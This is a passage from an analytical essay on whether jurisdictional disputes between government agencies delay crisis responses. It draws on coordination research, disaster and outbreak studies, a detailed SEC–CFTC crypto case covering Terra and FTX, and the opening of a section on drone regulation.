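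Consultation rules vary in how much power they give the consulted agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may, but need not, consult any other agency about an application to register a pesticide. Before it issues pesticide regulations, it must ask the Agriculture Department and the health department for their opinions. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its own response. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can reject another agency's recommendation on a hydropower licence only if it publishes findings that the recommendation conflicts with the law. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees.

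A stronger coordination rule makes outside advice harder to ignore, but it also makes it easier for the other agency to cause delay. A thirty-day limit makes the delay predictable, whereas a duty to obtain agreement can hold up a decision indefinitely. Emergency exceptions can prevent much of this delay. Federal agencies must normally consult wildlife officials before taking an action that might harm an endangered species, but in an emergency they may consult informally and complete the formal procedure once the emergency is under control.

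Memorandums of understanding are usually short, often less than ten pages, and agencies can sign them long before a crisis. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that, as a rule, only one of them would bring a case against any given company over prescription drug advertising. Policymakers in the 1930s had been unsure which agency should be responsible for that subject. An agreement can still leave other questions open. In 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission agreed on how to share trading data, but that did not prevent their later court fight.

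Agencies can also sign an agreement and then neglect it. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in August 2006, but it had little effect, and companies went on applying to one agency after another. More than three years later, in October 2009, the nine signed a new agreement after months of negotiation that involved the White House. It set clear deadlines, created a single shared record, and moved the lead role from the Energy Department to the agencies that managed the land or regulated the project. Freeman and Rossi credit the new agreement with preventing needless duplication, but give no figures for how long approvals took afterwards.

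Joint rulemaking binds agencies more firmly, because a rule has legal force and they can change it only by repeating the rulemaking procedure. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, forthcoming greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and separate standards from California that thirteen other states had adopted. President Obama announced a joint federal rule in May 2009, and the two agencies published it in May 2010. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and reconciled computer models that would otherwise have produced different results. Freeman worked on energy and climate policy in the White House at the time, so she knew the effort from the inside and had a stake in its reputation. A year is quick for a rule of that scale but far too slow for a first protective action. Joint rules are also uncommon, making up 139 of the 3,572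 federal rules issued in 2010.

The White House can move faster. The president can set a deadline by order, and a national security or economic council can bring agency heads together the same day. When agencies disagree about what the law allows, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can issue an opinion that settles the question for the executive branch, though it generally does so only when asked. Freeman and Rossi noted that presidents had less control over independent commissions, whose members they could not dismiss at will. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, partly to give financial regulators a forum for jurisdictional disputes.

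### When consultation takes longer than the dispute

Critics object that coordination takes time, which is scarce in a crisis. Freeman and Rossi accept that it requires staff and negotiation at the start, but they argue that critics wrongly compare it with a single agency acting alone. When agencies share a problem and don't coordinate, they can issue contradictory orders, duplicate investigations and get into disputes that become harder to resolve once each side has committed itself. Coordinating early can therefore save more time than it takes.

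Whether it does depends on how often disputes occur and how long they last. If consultation takes d days, and without it a dispute lasting L days would arise with probability p, consultation shortens the response on average only when

d < p × L

assuming that it prevents the dispute. Ten days of consultation would be worth spending to avoid an even chance of a thirty-day dispute, because the expected saving is fifteen days. If the chance of a dispute were one in five, the expected saving would be six days and the consultation would slow the response. For a danger that spreads within hours, d has to be very small. Agencies can manage that only if they have settled their roles, contacts and rules for sharing information beforehand.

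Few agencies prepare in this way without prompting. Freeman and Rossi report that seven of the nine financial regulators auditors examined in 2011 had no written policy for coordinating their rules. They propose that every agency adopt a policy that covers how to resolve disagreements over jurisdiction, and that memorandums carry expiry dates so that officials have to revisit them. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination required by statute can blur lines of responsibility and weaken the president's control over the agencies involved. That would be a serious drawback if the president had to decide between agencies in an emergency.

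Most cooperation between agencies on policy is voluntary, and Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that it works best where agencies see a shared gain and conflict is low. Consultation rules and memorandums are therefore weakest where turf disputes are worst. Where agencies are hostile to each other, Freeman and Rossi want a central coordinator with the authority to settle the dispute. But a coordinator, like a presidential order, cannot give agencies legal powers they lack. The nine agencies could combine their reviews of power lines because each already had legal authority over its own part of the decision.

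## The case that missing powers and staff matter more than boundaries

A third group of scholars and officials thinks agencies are usually slow because no statute lets them order the step that would help, because they lack staff, money or data, or because their leaders will not decide. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, federal officials had settled who was in charge, yet people in New Orleans waited days for food and buses. In this group's view, turf disputes are a symptom of these problems. An agency without a suitable power stretches an old statute and comes into conflict with another agency doing the same, and an agency without staff has good reason to decide that a problem belongs to somebody else. Settling the dispute would therefore shorten the public's wait only slightly. This view would help explain why an agency with few rivals responded slowly to the American infant formula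 shortage of 2022. It would also make staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence body, more worrying than any dispute about its boundaries.

### A merger cannot fill a gap

In *Designing Agencies* (2011), the law professor Jacob Gersen separates two choices that Congress makes when it grants power. One is exclusivity, whether a single agency or several hold the power, and the other is completeness, whether the power covers the whole subject or only part of it. Gersen calls a gap in coverage underlap.

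Merging two agencies removes the overlap between their powers but doesn't fill the gaps. Without new powers, the merged agency can order off the market only the products that one or both of the old agencies could. A merger statute can add powers, but the wider reach then comes from those powers, which Congress could have given to either of the old agencies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked power over tobacco for years. It long maintained that its statute gave it no such authority, then claimed the authority in the 1990s. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency did not have it. Congress granted it in 2009. Naming the FDA as lead agency for tobacco in 2000 would have achieved very little, because the agency had no legal power to regulate it.

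An agency may also deny a power it has. The EPA maintained that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, but in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covered them. The EPA had argued, among other things, that limiting carbon dioxide from cars would intrude on the Transportation Department, which sets fuel economy standards. The Court replied that the Transportation Department's role did not excuse the EPA from its own responsibilities. The EPA's brief described a jurisdictional problem, but the agency did not want to act. Gersen suggests that such "agency under-reaching" may come from a desire for autonomy, which is also Wilson's explanation for why agencies refuse tasks.

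Gersen notes that Congress might deliberately leave unclear which of several agencies has authority, so that each builds expertise and tries to claim the subject. But doubt about which agency has a power is closely related to doubt about whether any agency has it. Vague wording that encourages two agencies to prepare for a crisis could also lead a court to find, once one of them acts, that neither had the power.

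### Friction in eighteen disasters

If agencies quarrel because governments are weak, quarrels should be more common under weaker governments. In *Challenges to Coordination*, the political scientist Aldrich (2019) tested something close to this on eighteen disasters, from a cyclone in East Pakistan in 1970 to Hurricane Irma in 2017. He chose them to cover several continents, rich and poor countries, different systems of government and a wide range of damage. Most date from after 2001, when consistent data became available. Unlike most writing on turf wars, his study includes successes, such as the search for debris from the space shuttle Columbia.

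Coders read newspapers, academic articles and a disaster database, and scored each response from 0 (none) to 1 for friction between levels of government, and between officials and volunteers. They also recorded nine possible causes of friction: the country's level of development, its quality of governance, the economic cost, the share of the population killed, the number of non-governmental organisations per head, how far local and national authorities shared goals, local government capacity, logistics and planning.

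Aldrich first ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Friction was lower in more developed countries, in places with stronger transport and supply networks, and after costlier disasters. He suggests that cheaper disasters may not create enough urgency to make people cooperate. He then searched for combinations of factors that went with friction. The main combination, which accounted for about a fifth of the friction, was low development, low disaster cost, poor logistics, poor planning, goals that the authorities did not share, and fairly capable local governments. Perhaps local officials need some capacity before they can oppose the capital.

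Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines in 2013, scored 1. The president took over the relief effort, and a public feud between central and regional governments slowed it further. But only 60 of 2,250 local government employees in the city of Tacloban had reported for duty, so the response had already lost almost its entire local workforce when the feud broke out. The evacuation of lower Manhattan by boat on 11 September 2001 scored 0. The Coast Guard called for all available boats and exercised little control over those that came. The boats carried some 500,000 people away within the day.

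This is weak evidence for a ranking of causes. Eighteen cases are very few for nine factors, and Aldrich calls the regression more suggestive than definitive. The coders took both the friction and its supposed causes from published accounts, so a writer's knowledge that a response had failed may have influenced both scores. The Manhattan evacuation fits the regression badly on one point, because Aldrich classes its economic damage as low. He also did not measure how long any response took or how many agencies shared the power to act. His results support the claim that friction is greater where infrastructure is poor, but not the stronger claim that ending it would save little time.

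### What holds up the response to an outbreak

Public health officials have better data on timing, because many now measure themselves against a target called 7-1-7. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven more to complete early measures such as laboratory confirmation, treatment and public warnings. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

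Officials began to respond within a day of notification in 33 of the 41 events, but completed all the early measures within a week in only 20. A long argument over who should act would normally delay the start, but here the delays came later. Officials from the five countries also listed 129 causes of delay. Thirteen concerned laboratory confirmation, twelve concerned health workers who did not suspect the disease, and ten concerned the money and other resources to start a response. Six concerned coordination between agencies, and the total rises to 14, or 11%, if weak management of the response and poor information sharing between human and animal health services are included. Bochner and colleagues also cite a Nigerian fund for investigating outbreaks, which cut the median time to respond from six days to two without changing the boundaries between agencies.

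The countries chose which events to review, and the officials who listed the causes were judging their own systems. A larger study from Thailand gives the third view less support. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025, for which regional staff recorded 1,128 causes of delay.

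| Stage | Causes of delay recorded | Of which coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 597 | 31 (5%) |
| Notification | 234 | 96 (41%) |
| Response | 297 | 59 (20%) |

Poor coordination caused few delays in detecting a disease, where the usual problem was that patients sought care late. It was the largest cause of delay in notifying other offices. At the response stage, it was as common a cause as problems with laboratories or with health workers' training and awareness. Shortages of money, staff and supplies made up only 19 of the 1,128 causes of delay. Good coordination was also the most common reason staff gave for a prompt response. Most of the coordination problems were failures to pass on information, which can happen without a dispute. In one refugee camp, officials learned late of an outbreak of diarrhoea because aid workers had reported it through the wrong channel. Still, a country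 with working laboratories and enough staff may find that its remaining delays come from poor coordination between offices.

American states allow a direct comparison of centralised and local structures. In some, the state health department leads the investigation of food poisoning outbreaks, and in others local departments do. *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks Reported to National Surveillance, United States, 2009–2018* (White, Tillman and colleagues, 2022) counted 8,131 outbreaks that stayed within one state. The ten jurisdictions with the highest reporting rates averaged 62 outbreaks a year for every ten million people, and the ten with the lowest averaged 9. Five of the top ten and four of the bottom ten were centralised, a difference that chance could easily produce.

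Funding was much more closely associated with reporting. The top ten states received a median of $1.30 per resident in federal grants for controlling infectious disease, the middle group $0.81 and the bottom ten $0.44. But the bottom ten had more state health employees per resident than the top ten, though the difference was not statistically significant. States compete for the grants, so a capable department may both win more money and find more outbreaks, and White and colleagues accept that funding may only reflect existing capacity. They also did not measure how quickly reports were made, and they left out outbreaks that crossed state lines, where divided responsibility should do the most harm.

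Centralising information may help even in cases where centralising authority does not. According to *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent*, health agencies with a central database of consumer complaints detect more outbreaks than those without one. Such a database would remove one obstacle in Buzbee's regulatory commons, the scattering of complaints among offices, without changing any agency's powers.

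Allen (2015), in *Governance and One Health*, asked officials whether the structure of government had slowed them. She compared two American outbreaks of animal-borne disease that doctors had detected unusually fast, one of rabies and one of anthrax, with two salmonella outbreaks that had taken unusually long to detect. Eighteen people who had worked on these or similar outbreaks replied. The obstacle they named most often was not knowing whether or how they had to report a disease (44%), followed by poor diagnostic tests (33%). Only one thought the division of power between federal and state governments had affected detection, though three more thought it had affected the response. Nine thought institutional design made a difference, and only three of those described its effect as purely harmful.

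The diseases explain much of the difference in speed, since rabies and anthrax cause striking symptoms and one of the salmonella outbreaks was scattered across 21 states. Allen also points out that reporting duties confuse people partly because every state writes its own. Divided jurisdiction has made the rules harder to learn, so a doctor's ignorance of them is not just a training problem. The third view is weakest here, because divided responsibility can itself produce the ignorance, thin staffing and missing powers that the view's supporters treat as separate causes.

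### Three questions about a delay

Three questions can separate these explanations in a particular crisis:

1. Would the first agency have had the power to act if the second had not existed?
2. Did anyone with the power wait for another body's consent or view?
3. Did action follow quickly once the agencies had settled who was responsible?

The first agency is the one that came closest to acting. If it lacked the power to act, the analyst asks the same question about the second agency, and finds a gap only if neither had the power. When the analyst imagines that the second agency did not exist, they also ignore any exception its statute makes to the first agency's powers.

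Suppose home storage batteries begin to catch fire. A products agency can order unsafe consumer goods off the market, and an energy regulator oversees equipment connected to the grid. Officials recognise the danger on day 10, the recall comes on day 50, and newspapers report that the two agencies argued. At least three sequences of events could have led to that report.

In one case, the products agency drafts a recall at once. The energy regulator objects that grid equipment falls under its own authority, and the products agency holds the order back until a government lawyer rules in the agency's favour on day 47. In another, an old law exempts anything wired into a building from recall, and the energy regulator can set standards only for new models. The two agree on day 14 that the products agency will lead, but it cannot order a recall until the legislature removes the exemption on day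 48. In the last case, the regulator concedes on day 13 that the products agency has the power to order a recall, but the agency has only one engineer who can test batteries, and the tests last until day 49.

| | Dispute | Gap | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power without the other agency? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waited for another body? | Yes, 37 days | No, neither had the power | Only 3 days |
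| Quick action after settlement? | Yes, 3 days | No, 36 days | No, 37 days |
| Jurisdictional delay | 37 days | 4 days | 3 days |

If a lead agency had been named in advance, the recall would have come weeks earlier in the first case and at most a few days earlier in the others.

The answers do not show whether an agency lacks staff or has leaders who are afraid to act. In either case the agency has the power to act, is not waiting for anyone, and still does nothing. Only internal records, such as a finished but unsigned recall order, would reveal the reason. Quick action after a dispute is settled can also mislead. If the engineer in the first history had needed until day 46 to finish the tests, waiting for the ruling on day 47 would have delayed action by one day, yet all three answers would be the same.

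Agencies may also wait for each other without saying so, as in the volunteer's dilemma. This leaves no letter requesting consent, so an analyst would wrongly answer "no" to the second question. The first question can be hard to answer at the time, as it was for tobacco, when the FDA's lawyers believed the agency had a power that the Supreme Court later said it lacked. An analyst therefore needs to record what officials believed as well as what a court decided.

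The test also misses turf disputes that caused harm before the crisis, such as one that blocked a statute for years. The products agency may have had only one engineer because each body expected the other to hire engineers, but the three answers would still point only to weak capacity.

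## Crypto: did the dispute between the SEC and the CFTC delay action?

For most of the past decade, two American agencies claimed authority over crypto assets, which are digital tokens traded online. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. Investors and customers lost tens of billions of dollars in 2022, when the token TerraUSD collapsed in May and the exchange FTX failed in November. Many people in Congress and the industry blamed the dispute between the agencies. Once each crisis had begun, the dispute delayed the response little or not at all. Before then, it may have helped delay a law that would have put exchanges such as FTX's American arm under federal supervision.

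### Why a token could be a security or a commodity

The usual test for a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about Howey, a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to farm them for the buyers. Under the Howey test, a sale is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

Many token sales look like securities offerings at first. A team sells tokens to pay for software it has not finished, and buyers hope the team's work will raise the price. A few years later, the software may run on thousands of computers with nobody in charge, and the token looks more like a commodity such as gold, which people buy without relying on any company. The legal definition of a commodity does not help distinguish the two, because Congress made it broad enough to cover nearly anything on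 which people trade futures. Sales of the same token can also be classified differently. The SEC sued Ripple over its sales of the token XRP in December 2020, and in July 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple had sold securities when it dealt directly with institutions but not when it sold to anonymous buyers on exchanges.

Which agency had jurisdiction mattered because their powers differ. Anyone who runs a market in securities must register with the SEC, and brokers must keep customers' money apart from their own. The CFTC has comparable powers over futures exchanges. But people who buy bitcoin outright do so in the spot market, the market for immediate delivery, where the CFTC can generally act only after something has gone wrong. In 2010 Congress let the CFTC sue for fraud and manipulation in spot commodity markets, but did not let it require ordinary spot exchanges to register, hold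 capital, separate customers' money or let the agency inspect their books. American exchanges mostly operated under state money-transmitter licences, which legislators had designed for firms that wire cash.

If a token was not a security, no federal agency could supervise the exchange that sold it, although the SEC and the CFTC had overlapping authority over fraud.

Both agencies acted on the parts of the crypto market they could reach, although Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons might have predicted that they would hold back. The SEC brought 125 enforcement actions related to crypto between April 2021 and December 2024, according to *How SEC And CFTC Are Attempting To End Their 'Turf War'* (Riely, Boyle and Sadeghi, 2026). Digital asset cases made up nearly half of the CFTC's enforcement work in fiscal year 2023. The agencies sometimes clashed. In July 2022 the SEC brought an insider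 trading case against a former manager at the exchange Coinbase and alleged that nine tokens were securities. Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner, publicly objected that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits.

### The earlier dispute over stock-index futures

The two agencies had fought over a new product before. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over futures. In 1977 the Kansas City Board of Trade applied to list a future on a stock index. The contract's value depended entirely on stocks, and the SEC wanted a say in it. The CFTC did not approve it until February 1982, more than four years later.

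By then the two chairmen, John Shad at the SEC and Philip Johnson at the CFTC, had agreed on how to divide jurisdiction, and Congress turned the Shad–Johnson accord into law in 1982. The CFTC kept futures, including those on broad stock indexes, and the SEC kept options on stocks and stock indexes. They could not agree on futures on a single company's shares, so the accord banned those contracts, supposedly while the agencies studied them. Congress lifted the ban only in December 2000, and trading began in November 2002, two decades after the accord.

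The absence of single-stock futures was not an emergency, so the episode is weak evidence about emergencies. It does show how two agencies can settle a dispute at the expense of a third party. Each chairman found it easier to accept a product that neither agency regulated than one that his rival regulated. The accord also relied on sorting contracts into fixed types, which is harder to do with a token that may start out like a share and later lose the company behind it.

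### Terra

TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar. Most stablecoin issuers back their tokens with dollars or Treasury bills. Terraform Labs, a Singapore company co-founded by Do Kwon, relied mainly on a swap with a second token, Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, or the reverse. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna and make two cents, and this buying would push the price back up.

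The arrangement depended on people wanting Luna. With Luna at $80, swapping a million TerraUSD creates 12,500 new Luna. With Luna at $1, the same swap creates a million Luna, which drives the price down further, so the next swap creates even more. Holders began to pull out on 7 May 2022. Within a week both tokens were nearly worthless and had lost about $40 billion in market value.

American officials had some warning. The SEC had been investigating Terraform since May 2021, though over a different product, tokens that tracked the prices of American shares. It served Kwon with a subpoena that September, and he sued to block it. A court ordered him to comply in February 2022, and he lost his appeal in June, a month after the crash. In November 2021, a Treasury-led group of regulators that included the SEC and the CFTC had also asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins.

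Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen raised the run on TerraUSD in Senate testimony on 10 May 2022, a reasonable date for when the government recognized the crisis. Three days later, little was left to protect. A dispute between the agencies could therefore have delayed a useful response by at most three days, and no agency had a tool that would have stopped the run in that time. The SEC sued Terraform in February 2023. In March, federal prosecutors charged Kwon with both securities fraud and commodities fraud over the same scheme, so they did not have to choose between the two.

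A judge ruled in December 2023 that TerraUSD and Luna were securities, so the SEC had jurisdiction before they crashed. There is no sign that it was waiting for the CFTC. The SEC was delayed because a foreign company resisted its subpoena and because SEC staff were looking at another product. A rule on reserves might have prevented the crash, but Congress did not pass a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, until July 2025.

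### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried opened the crypto exchange FTX in 2019. Customers believed that it was holding their deposits, but his trading firm, Alameda Research, was borrowing them. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX stopped paying them on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with about $8 billion of customer money missing.

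| | Terra | FTX |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | May 2021: SEC opens an inquiry into another Terraform product | February 2018: regulators tell the Senate that no federal agency supervises spot exchanges |
| Recognition as a crisis | 10 May 2022 | 8 November 2022 |
| Settlement of who acts | None; each body used its own powers | None; each body used its own powers |
| First protective action | None in time; SEC sues in February 2023 | 10 November: Bahamas regulator freezes assets. 13 December: American charges |
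| Control | About 13 May 2022, with the value gone | 11 November 2022, when the bankruptcy court takes over |

In February 2018, before FTX existed, the chairmen of the SEC and the CFTC testified together to the Senate banking committee and warned about the gap in the law. Officials repeated the warning many times. On 3 October 2022, five weeks before FTX stopped withdrawals, the Financial Stability Oversight Council asked for legislation to close the gap.

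American authorities then moved quickly for a case against an international exchange. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December at the request of the United States. The next day, 35 days after FTX had stopped paying its customers, the SEC and the CFTC both sued him and prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment. The SEC accused him of deceiving people who had bought shares in FTX, which were plainly securities. The CFTC accused him of fraud involving commodities such as bitcoin, and prosecutors charged the scheme as a whole, so nobody had to decide whether FTX's tokens were securities or commodities before filing.

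Under the formula for jurisdictional delay, a dispute could have delayed action by at most 35 days, and there is no sign that it caused even one day of delay. By then, FTX had operated for three and a half years without a federal supervisor. Most of the harm happened during that period, which the formula does not count.

### The unit that the CFTC supervised

The CFTC did supervise one part of the FTX group. In October 2021 FTX's smaller American exchange, FTX US, bought LedgerX, a derivatives exchange and clearing house registered with the CFTC. (A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure both are paid.) CFTC rules required LedgerX to hold customers' property separately.

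Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate agriculture committee on 1 December 2022 that LedgerX's customer property was secure because the rules had kept it separate from the rest of the FTX group. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept operating. Behnam also disclosed that he and his staff had met FTX's representatives ten times in fourteen months to discuss a plan for LedgerX to clear leveraged trades without brokers. In those meetings the CFTC could question LedgerX's managers about LedgerX, but it had no power to inspect the exchanges that were losing the money.

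Behnam wanted Congress to give him that power, so he had a reason to emphasize the contrast. Still, LedgerX shared an owner with the exchanges that failed, and its customers kept their money. Similarly, Japan's financial regulator required exchanges to separate customers' assets, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their funds from February 2023, long before most other FTX customers got anything back.

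Having one clear supervisor helped the Bahamas act fast in the FTX crisis but did not lead it to notice the fraud in time. FTX moved its headquarters there in 2021 and registered a subsidiary with the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, under a 2020 law written for digital asset exchanges. The commission had no domestic rival, yet the fraud continued for more than a year. When the crisis came, the commission froze the subsidiary's assets within two days.

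American supervision would have had limited reach anyway. Most of the missing money belonged to customers of FTX's international exchange, which officially did not accept Americans. A federal supervisor at FTX US would have directly protected its smaller group of customers, and might have noticed signs of trouble in the rest of FTX. Other American agencies did notice smaller problems. In August 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation ordered FTX US to stop suggesting that the government insured its customers' funds, and by October Texas was investigating its interest-bearing accounts.

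### Dispute or gap?

Bankman-Fried blamed divided regulation. In December 2021 FTX published policy principles calling for a single primary regulator for each trading platform. He told senators in February 2022 that the CFTC should have a larger role, and that August FTX backed a bill to let the agency supervise spot exchanges. Days after FTX collapsed, he agreed with a Vox reporter that his kind words about regulation had been "just PR". A jury later convicted him of fraud. His complaint is poor evidence that the dispute was to blame, since an honest exchange would not have needed a new law to stop it from misusing customers' deposits.

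The three questions from the home battery example give a better answer.

Even if the SEC had not existed, the CFTC would have lacked the power to supervise spot exchanges, because its statute did not provide for it. The SEC's position is less clear, but at best it had power over part of the market. Gary Gensler, its chairman from 2021 to 2025, maintained that most tokens were securities and that exchanges listing them should register. But, as Riely and colleagues explain, the rules generally kept securities and other assets off the same platform, so an exchange that registered would have had to choose between those tokens and bitcoin and ether, which made up most of its trading. The courts never settled the question for a large exchange. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 and dropped the case in February 2025.

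No record suggests that any body with the power to act waited for another. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC needed the other's permission for the penalties they imposed. In October 2021 the CFTC fined the company behind Tether, the largest stablecoin, and in February 2022 the SEC and a group of states penalised the crypto lender BlockFi.

The SEC and the CFTC settled who was responsible in March 2026, and within a week they jointly told the industry how they would classify tokens. But by December, no federal agency could yet compel a spot exchange to accept supervision. The dispute had delayed the classification, but everything that depended on a supervisor had to wait because no agency had this power.

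The answers point to a gap. But the test cannot detect a dispute that kept the gap open, and there are reasons to suspect one here. After FTX failed, Behnam asked Congress for new powers, while Gensler insisted that existing law already covered most of the market. A legislator who preferred to do nothing could cite either. Congress is divided along the same boundary, because the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC and the banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC. A law on crypto markets would therefore move power between committees as well as agencies.

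### Peace between the agencies, and no law

President Trump's appointees ended the dispute. On 5 September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and Pham, by then the CFTC's acting chairman, issued a joint statement, which Markets Media's *SEC, CFTC Set Priorities for Harmonization* (2025) prints in full. They warned that "inaction by one or both agencies" could leave a regulatory "no man's land", and blamed poor coordination for driving new products overseas. Their priorities were longer trading hours, prediction markets, futures without an expiry date and exemptions for new kinds of trading. Neither Terra nor FTX appears in the statement. The two chairmen were concerned about delays in approving products, like the one Kansas City had faced.

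On 11 March 2026 the SEC and CFTC signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which replaced a narrower agreement from 2018. They promised to reject a "turf war" mentality and to follow a "minimum effective dose" approach to regulation. Several clauses would matter in a crisis. Each agency will try to warn the other in advance of events that could harm a shared market, and will share data about a specific incident on request. When an investigation begins that may involve both agencies' jurisdictions, staff are to flag it for consultation. Where appropriate, they will also confer before either agency sends a Wells notice, the letter that tells a company to expect charges. A senior-level team will be the contact point.

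The memorandum does not bind either agency, and each shares information at its own discretion. Its consultation clause has no deadline, so consultation could take longer than a collapse like Terra's, which ran its course in a week. The memorandum also does not change either agency's powers, so it could not close the gap in spot markets. Six days after the memorandum, the two commissions issued a joint interpretation that sorts crypto assets into categories and explains how securities law applies to common activities. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) calls the interpretation the first concrete result of the new arrangement.

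The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, known as the Clarity Act, was meant to close the gap. The House passed a version in July 2025. The Senate's version would have split oversight between the agencies and given the CFTC most of it, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). On 15 September 2026, a Senate motion to take up the bill received 49 votes, with 50 against, and needed 60 to pass. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Senators therefore never voted separately on the bill's rules against market manipulation, as EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) points out.

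The SEC and the CFTC had ended their dispute six months before the bill was defeated in September, which weakens the claim that the dispute was what had kept the law from passing before. Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* attributes the defeat to Democrats who found the bill's ethics safeguards too weak. Opponents also thought the rules too lenient on the industry. In July, though, PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) still described the boundary between the two agencies as politically central to the negotiations.

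The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless the Senate revives it. Democrats won both chambers in November. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass before January and reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader one with more protection for investors. According to *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*, from the newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026), the bill will not pass in its current form, and Elizabeth Warren, a longstanding critic of the industry, is likely to chair the Senate banking committee.

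Meanwhile the CFTC is going ahead without Congress. Its chairman, Michael Selig, wants exchanges already registered for derivatives to add spot crypto trading under a federal framework. The agency is taking comments on the framework until 14 December. Selig told CNBC that new firms were also interested in registering, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). The framework would cover only exchanges that chose to register, which the next FTX presumably would not. According to Daodu's *CFTC Chairman Expresses Disappointment with Congress While Advancing Crypto Regulations* (2026), the agency's authority has hard limits that could leave millions of traders exposed.

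### What the critics think is lost

Critics of the new arrangement see the old rivalry as a safeguard. A company that had satisfied one agency could still be sued by the other, an example of the redundancy Landau defended. Staff are now supposed to consult each other at the outset about overlapping cases, with the stated aim of avoiding duplicate penalties. That consultation could end an investigation that one agency would have pursued on its own.

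But that safeguard had already failed before anyone signed the memorandum. The SEC was aggressive toward crypto under President Biden and changed course sharply under President Trump, as NPR describes, and the same presidential election changed the direction of the CFTC's leadership. Supporters of the Clarity Act cite this history to argue for a statute, which the next administration could not discard as easily as a policy.

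The other objection concerned which agency would have gained power under the bill. Critics told NPR that the industry favoured the CFTC because it expected lighter scrutiny from a far smaller agency. Industry executives denied this, and the administration's regulators defended their oversight. Democrats also feared that companies would issue stock-like interests as tokens to escape the SEC. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's leading advocate, replied that it already covered anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security" (quoted by Daodu). Officials would then have to judge equivalence case by case, which could revive the argument over what counts as a security.

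In 2024 the CFTC had about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $365 million, compared with about 5,000 staff and $2.1 billion at the SEC. Behnam estimated in 2022 that supervising spot crypto markets would cost the CFTC an extra $112 million over three years. The CFTC has also lacked internal checks, because Selig was the only member of the five-seat commission when he became chairman in December 2025.

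LedgerX is the best evidence against these critics, because the small CFTC protected the customers of an exchange it could inspect. But LedgerX was a minor exchange, and the rules it followed were decades old and familiar to the staff who enforced them. If Congress gave the CFTC the whole spot market without enough funding to oversee it, weak oversight would replace a gap in oversight, and customers might not notice the difference until an exchange stopped paying them.

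## Drones: one owner of the airspace, many people who must respond

Unlike crypto spot exchanges, which no federal agency supervised, American airspace has had a single regulator, the FAA, since 1958. The FAA decides who may fly, where and how high, but it has no force that can bring a drone down. The people who first notice a dangerous drone are usually police officers, airport staff or soldiers. Clear authority helped officials stop flights quickly at Gatwick airport in 2018 and at El Paso in 2026. It did not help anyone find out what was in the air in those cases or in New Jersey in 2024, or stop the FAA and the Pentagon from acting against each other.

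### Who controls the air above a town

Federal law gives the United States government exclusive sovereignty over the country's airspace, and the FAA treats a drone as an aircraft. Its 2016 rule for small drones generally requires pilots to keep their drones below 400 feet and in sight. Towns can still decide where drones take off and land, and they can prosecute an owner who uses one to spy on the neighbours.

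*Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) tested the boundary between federal and local authority over drones. Newton, a suburb of Boston, had passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, and Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone licence, challenged four parts of it. These required drone owners to register their drones with the city, keep them in sight, get the landowner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private land, and get the city's permission to fly over public land at any height.

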